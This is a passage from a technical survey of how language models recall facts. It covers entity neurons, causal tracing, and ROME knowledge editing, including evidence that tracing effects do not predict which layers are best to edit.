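Yona and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affect recall. In the suppression test, they multiplied a neuron's activation by factors down to −3. For the Obama neuron, this reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test.

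The injection test used questions that did not name the entity, such as "Who is the spouse of X?". It set the state at "X" to the average over many entities and then activated a single neuron. On 109 questions that Qwen answered correctly when the name was present, activating the correct entity's neuron put the first token of the correct answer among the top five in 63.3% of cases. The rate was 1.8% with another entity's neuron, and also 1.8% with the average state alone.

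| Model | Neurons that passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The table counts entities by a stricter measure based on the answer's probability, and allows up to five neurons per entity. The effect is strong in Qwen2.5-7B and rare in Llama and Mistral. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall about the control entity. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B kept the same best neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but the causal evidence was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Even the results for Qwen2.5-7B are somewhat optimistic, because Yona and colleagues chose the injection strength separately for each entity, with factors of up to 200.

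Several findings suggest that the neurons respond to more than a string of letters. Paris had the same neuron in different scripts, and the FBI had the same neuron under its abbreviation and its full name. But in the published list, Madrid also shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. These neurons may respond mainly to the last word of the name, which would make them poor markers of the entity.

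The search's design also favours neurons that respond to an entity whatever the prompt asks about it. A neuron that responded only when the prompt asked about Trump's birthplace would have an inconsistent activation and a low score, so the study can't rule out neurons specific to one fact. It does show that, for many entities in one model, one neuron in a very early layer is enough to give later layers access to facts about the entity. Those layers work normally during the injection, so they may well supply the facts.

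### Recalling a fact or describing an entity

For subject-first prompts in GPT-style models, the early site seems to recognise and describe an entity rather than recall one particular fact. The state there cannot be specific to the requested fact, because the causal mask hides the later tokens that specify it. The evidence from the attributes, the indiscriminate subject heads and the probes suggests that the state describes the entity with several facts at once, so some recall does seem to happen there.

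It is less certain how far this description goes beyond identity. Hochman and colleagues inserted subject states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B into a new prompt designed to make the model write the entity's name. They considered only layers whose states were sufficient to produce the requested answer. At least one of those states yielded the full name for only 12.9% of the facts in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. This is evidence against the view that the states encode only the entity's identity, though a model may represent an entity in a form that this prompt fails to turn into a name.

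Swapping subject states between prompts that ask the same question doesn't show whether a state identifies the subject or already contains the answer. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, made such swaps in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the state at "France" with the one at "Japan" in a prompt about capitals made the model name Tokyo. These swaps succeeded 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers, whereas early-layer swaps at the prompt's last token succeeded only about 2.4% of the time. But the model would say "Tokyo" whether the inserted state meant "Japan" or already contained its capital.

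With relation-first prompts, swapping states between questions about different relations would distinguish these possibilities. For example, the state at "Japan" in a question about Japan's language could replace the state at "France" in a question about France's capital. If the model then answered "Tokyo", that would indicate that the state carries the entity, while "Japanese" would indicate that it carries the answer to the first question. Agarwal made this kind of swap only at the last token.

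With subject-first prompts, the test would have to change one attribute inside the state. Researchers could estimate the difference between "in Seattle" and "in Paris" from other landmarks, add it to the state at "le", and hold the later MLP outputs at that token fixed so that they added no new information. If the model then placed the Space Needle in Paris but still gave its correct architect and opening year, the state would contain the city as a separate fact. If changing the location always changed the other answers too, the state would be closer to an identity code.

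Existing attempts come close to this test but don't settle the question. Yona and colleagues optimised a vector to change the name of Obama's spouse while preserving other facts about him, but they tried only one case, and optimisation can find a route that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and colleagues found that a ROME edit at the subject often affects unrelated facts. After an edit that made Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, GPT-2 XL also gave Shanghai Shenhua as his club. In their test, the original answer to an unrelated question remained more likely than the inserted one in only 41.1% of cases. This could mean that the facts in the state are entangled, or that the edit adds "Chinese" so strongly that heads pick it up whatever the question.

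## Whether tracing shows where a fact can be edited

Meng and colleagues developed ROME to test whether the weights of the middle MLPs store facts, which tracing cannot show. ROME edits a fact by changing a single weight matrix. One such edit made the model treat Lionel Messi as a native speaker of Chinese. If one of the middle MLPs stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, a researcher should be able to rewrite the link there, and edits should work best where traces show the largest effects. On average they did, but when Hase and colleagues later compared edits and traces fact by fact, they found almost no relation between them.

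### How ROME changes one fact

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W_{proj}$, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the intermediate vector $n$ at the last subject token, and the value is the MLP's output. This differs from the account of Geva and colleagues, in which every neuron has its own key.

An edit needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ for the new fact. To get the key, the program runs the model on the subject's name after several short random texts and averages the intermediate vectors at the name's last token. To get the value, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris", when substituted for the MLP's normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the edit doesn't change how the model describes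 what the Space Needle is.

The program then changes the matrix $W$ (short for $W_{proj}$) to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the edit should produce and the value the old matrix produces. The matrix $C$, estimated from 100,000 intermediate vectors for Wikipedia text, describes which keys the layer usually receives. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share, which limits the damage to other facts. The update has rank one because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

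For any key $k$ that reaches the edited layer, the output is now

$$\hat W k = Wk + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k$$

If $k$ equals $k_*$, this gives exactly $v_*$. If $k$ and $k_*$ have little in common, the second term is close to zero and the output hardly changes. The calculation doesn't depend on what $W$ contained before, so the formula would install the new value just as well in a matrix that had never stored anything about the Space Needle.

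### The sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which they chose because it lies at the centre of the MLP effects in their traces. They tested the method on 7,500 CounterFact records, one edit at a time. After the edit, the new object was more probable than the old one for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the original object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 87.9% on rephrased prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

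To check the location, Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at every layer and with keys from different tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where both generalisation to new wordings and specificity to the subject peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, and the largest effect in the MLP traces was at layer 17. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, spread to other subjects, or both. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations.

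The agreement is unlikely to be luck, but it could result from how information flows through the model, regardless of where the fact is stored. At "Space", the key can't identify the tower because the name is incomplete. In the lowest layers at "le", the vector may not yet combine the parts of the name, so an edit there would also affect other names with the same ending. In the upper layers, later tokens have already read the information they use from "le" through attention, so a new value comes too late. In the layers between, the key identifies the subject and later tokens can still use the value. A restored state has to meet much the same conditions to have a large effect in a trace.

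### Edits and traces compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one with ROME, separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. They measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the false object's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o_{\text{false}}] - P_{\text{original}}[o_{\text{false}}]}{1 - P_{\text{original}}[o_{\text{false}}]}$$

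They compared this score with the normalised tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer, using five-layer MLP windows.

ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effects far from that layer, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing showed where to edit a fact, edits at layer 6 should work better for facts with larger tracing effects there. They worked very slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

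Hase and colleagues also measured what fraction of the variation in the rewrite score could be predicted from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Predictor | $R^2$ for the rewrite score |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains another 0.1% of the variation.

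The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it must come from the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, so the choice among those layers can explain very little of the variation in scores. The high scores are also a problem for the correlations within a layer. If almost every edit at layer 6 succeeds, the tracing effect has hardly any variation to predict.

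Results on other measures answer most of this objection. Scores for rephrased prompts vary much more. The choice of layer alone explains 27.9% of that variation, the tracing effect alone explains 0.1%, and the two together explain 30.3%. The tracing effect therefore adds 2.4 percentage points to what the choice of layer explains, which is no reason to edit the layer where the tracing effect peaks. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the original prompt, rephrased prompts and similar subjects, the average was somewhat negatively related to the tracing effect at most layers.

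Normalisation could also have hidden a relation, but the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006 with unnormalised measures. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of questions, with ten-layer windows, and when the important layers were identified by setting MLP outputs to zero in a clean run. No layer of GPT-J showed a positive correlation when only the effect at the last subject token was used.

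Because most facts may be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts with sharply concentrated effects, where no more than three other layers reached half of the largest effect. For these facts, the tracing effect alone explained 2.0% of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 92.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%.

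### Why the averages agree

The 2022 sweep and the results for GPT-J are compatible. Meng and colleagues compared the average editing result at each layer with the average tracing result, and these averages can rise and fall together across layers even if the results for individual facts don't.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 8 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
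| Tracing effect, fact C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Edit success, every fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Ranking the layers by average tracing effect gives the same order as ranking them by edit success, with layer 8 first. At layer 8, fact B has half the tracing effect of the other two facts but is just as easy to edit. Fact B's own tracing effect is largest at layer 3, but editing it there works less well than at layer 8.

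This pattern arises when edit success depends on something that all facts share. One plausible candidate is how well later layers can use a vector added at a given depth. The average trace then roughly indicates a good depth for editing, and the differences between traces of individual facts add almost no further information.

### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Tracing restores a true fact but ROME installs a false one, so the mismatch might come from comparing different tasks. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing problem. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table shows how much the tracing effect improved predictions of the rewrite score, using the largest improvement among the four methods.

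| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard task) | Clean | Make a false object likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Make the model give its answer from the corrupted run | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make the true object unlikely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make the true object more likely | 0.011 |
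| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make the true object likely despite the noise | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the most similar to tracing. The editing method changes the MLP's weights until its output brings back the correct answer in a noisy run. If the edited MLP reproduced its clean output exactly, the edit would have the same effect at that token as restoring that output in a trace.

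Even here the relation is weak. The gains were 0.027 and 0.032 with the two kinds of fine-tuning, 0.009 with MEMIT and only 0.003 with ROME. Editing a fixed early-to-middle layer still worked better than editing the layer that tracing picked out. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because changing the target or the direction of the edit had made little difference in the other tasks.

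One likely reason for the weak relation is that a trace measures only the effect of the MLP's output in the clean run. An edit can use any vector that has the desired effect, including one much stronger than anything the layer normally adds. Editing a layer may therefore be a good way to shift the prediction towards "Paris" even if the layer's clean output contributes nothing to "Seattle".

Fact Erasure can succeed at a layer that never held the fact, because the editor only has to make "Seattle" improbable, and the layer can do that by adding a vector that lowers the word's probability. Erasure is therefore a less direct test of storage than it might seem.

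### Overriding a fact without touching it

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Editing an early-to-middle layer would then work because one layer can override what others contribute. The residual stream is a sum, so a strong vector for "Paris" from layer 6 can outweigh contributions to "Seattle" from layers 16 to 20, even though the weights of those layers haven't changed.

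This resembles the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle-layer MLP could hold any given fact, which they based on a study by Zhao and colleagues. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that layers can't be swapped arbitrarily without great damage, which they say would make their own hypothesis surprising. They leave the question open.

Benz and colleagues give an example in which an edit seems to override a stored fact rather than rewrite it. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they converted the model's intermediate states into token scores, "South" became the top token only at layer 42 of 48. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the existing memory, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. However,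 this is a single case, and a strongly optimised value might surface early wherever the original fact is stored.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a mechanism by which such edits could work. They begin with activations rather than weights. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be an MLP's intermediate vectors for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, $W_{proj}$ maps 6,400 entries to 1,600, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the intermediate vector have no effect on the output. A direction $d$ in this inert part may differ between the two landmarks without influencing the prediction. Another direction, $e$, may be able to push the output from Paris to Rome but have the same value for both landmarks, so that it normally lies dormant. Now suppose a researcher takes the combined direction $(d+e)/\sqrt{2}$, with $d$ and $e$ perpendicular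 and of length one, and copies the Colosseum's value along it into the run for the Eiffel Tower. The MLP's output changes by

$$\Delta m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[d^{T}(n_B - n_A)\big]\,W_{proj}\,e$$

The inert direction supplies the difference between the landmarks, and the dormant direction carries it into the residual stream. The model then answers "Rome", even though this MLP does not normally help distinguish the two cities.

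Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them changed the predicted object, but the effect disappeared when they removed the inert part. Copying the whole intermediate vector, which should transfer any fact the layer contributes, had a negligible effect. They showed that across a wide range of middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to a similar intervention along one direction. For the task with John and Mary, they found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

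ROME needs a layer where the intermediate vector identifies the subject and a new vector can still influence the answer. Many layers satisfy both conditions, which explains how edits can succeed where tracing shows no effect. This doesn't rule out that layers with large tracing effects store facts.

A trace measures which activations carry the answer in the unedited model, and an edit can change the answer without using the same activations, so the missing correlation does not refute the traces. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, though nobody had checked fact by fact whether tracing and editing agree on the token.

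But the results remove most of the support that editing seemed to give the storage claim. If ROME succeeds at layers with and without large tracing effects, its success at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL can't show that layer 18 held the original fact. The lack of correlation between tracing effects and editing success doesn't show where the fact is stored either. Editing may work without targeting the place where the fact is stored, tracing may fail to identify that place, or both.

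### Later tests of layer choice

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traces several models and edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest combined effect, which are layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8 to 14 in OLMo2-7B. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to edit rules such as formulas. In its traces, formulas and verbal descriptions have their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, and worked instances in layers 13 to 15, so the method edits two groups of layers. Good results from such edits support the traces only if the same edits do worse at layers the traces did not select.

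Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, made this kind of comparison in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They edited every fact at every layer with a revised version of ROME to find the best layer for each fact and the best single layer for a whole dataset, which they call a golden layer. They also tested the layer that causal tracing selected. The table gives average accuracy on the edited prompt for three cases. WikiBio is a dataset of longer biographical texts.

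| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.942 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

Choosing a separate layer for each fact gains little on CounterFact, as the GPT-J results would suggest. In all three models, using one fixed layer on that dataset came within 1.3 percentage points of choosing the best layer for each fact. Tracing missed the best fixed layer by a wide margin on WikiBio and by a smaller one on CounterFact, the dataset on which researchers developed the method.

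Datta and colleagues also found that tracing picks better layers than random choice, so the average trace contains some information about where to edit. Their own method did better than tracing in most comparisons. For each layer, it compares the gradient for the old answer with the gradient for the new one, which measures how the layer's weights affect both. This is more relevant to editing than the effect of restoring an activation, and it was much faster to compute.

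Park and Jo also chose layers by testing them. They adapted MEMIT to the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, edited 500 CounterFact facts at every run of four adjacent layers, and picked the run with the best combined success on the original and rephrased prompts. The best layers were 4 to 7 in both diffusion models, 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B, and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B. Edits worked best at the last subject token, less well at the first subject token, and much worse at tokens after the subject.

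These layers partly overlap with the traced ones. In LLaDA, ranking the layers by tracing effect gave almost the same order as ranking them by edit success, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits continued to work in higher layers where the tracing effect had declined. Both figures compare averages over different sets of facts, so the high value for LLaDA doesn't conflict with the lack of a relation for individual facts in GPT-J.

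The best token to edit can also differ from the one where tracing effects peak. In DiffuGPT-m, tracing effects peaked at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded for only 62% of facts, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

A well-chosen location doesn't guarantee a successful edit either. When Park and Jo lengthened the new object from one token to four, the success rate fell from 92% to 27% in LLaDA, but only from 98% to 89% in Llama 3. LLaDA fills in a long answer over several steps, and the editing method had optimised the new value only for the step when the whole answer is still masked. Including partly completed answers in the optimisation raised the four-token rate to 73% at the same layers, so the first failure was not due to where the model stores the fact.

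The best layer also depends on what counts as a good edit. Park and Jo did not consider specificity when choosing a layer because the layers that scored highest on it tended to change the target fact too little. Hase and colleagues measured how much edits to GPT-J disturbed the model's general description of the subject. Edits at later layers usually disturbed it less, contrary to the trend for most other measures.

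Localisation may matter more for how long an edit lasts than for whether it works at first. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares the weights that different methods select for editing CounterFact facts. Causal tracing selected a smaller share of the MLPs that look up facts about the subject than of the components that extract the answer. According to the paper, this makes edits less robust, because the lookup stays largely intact. But editing without any localisation showed the same imbalance, so tracing alone can't be the cause. The argument also depends on whether other methods identified the lookup MLPs correctly.
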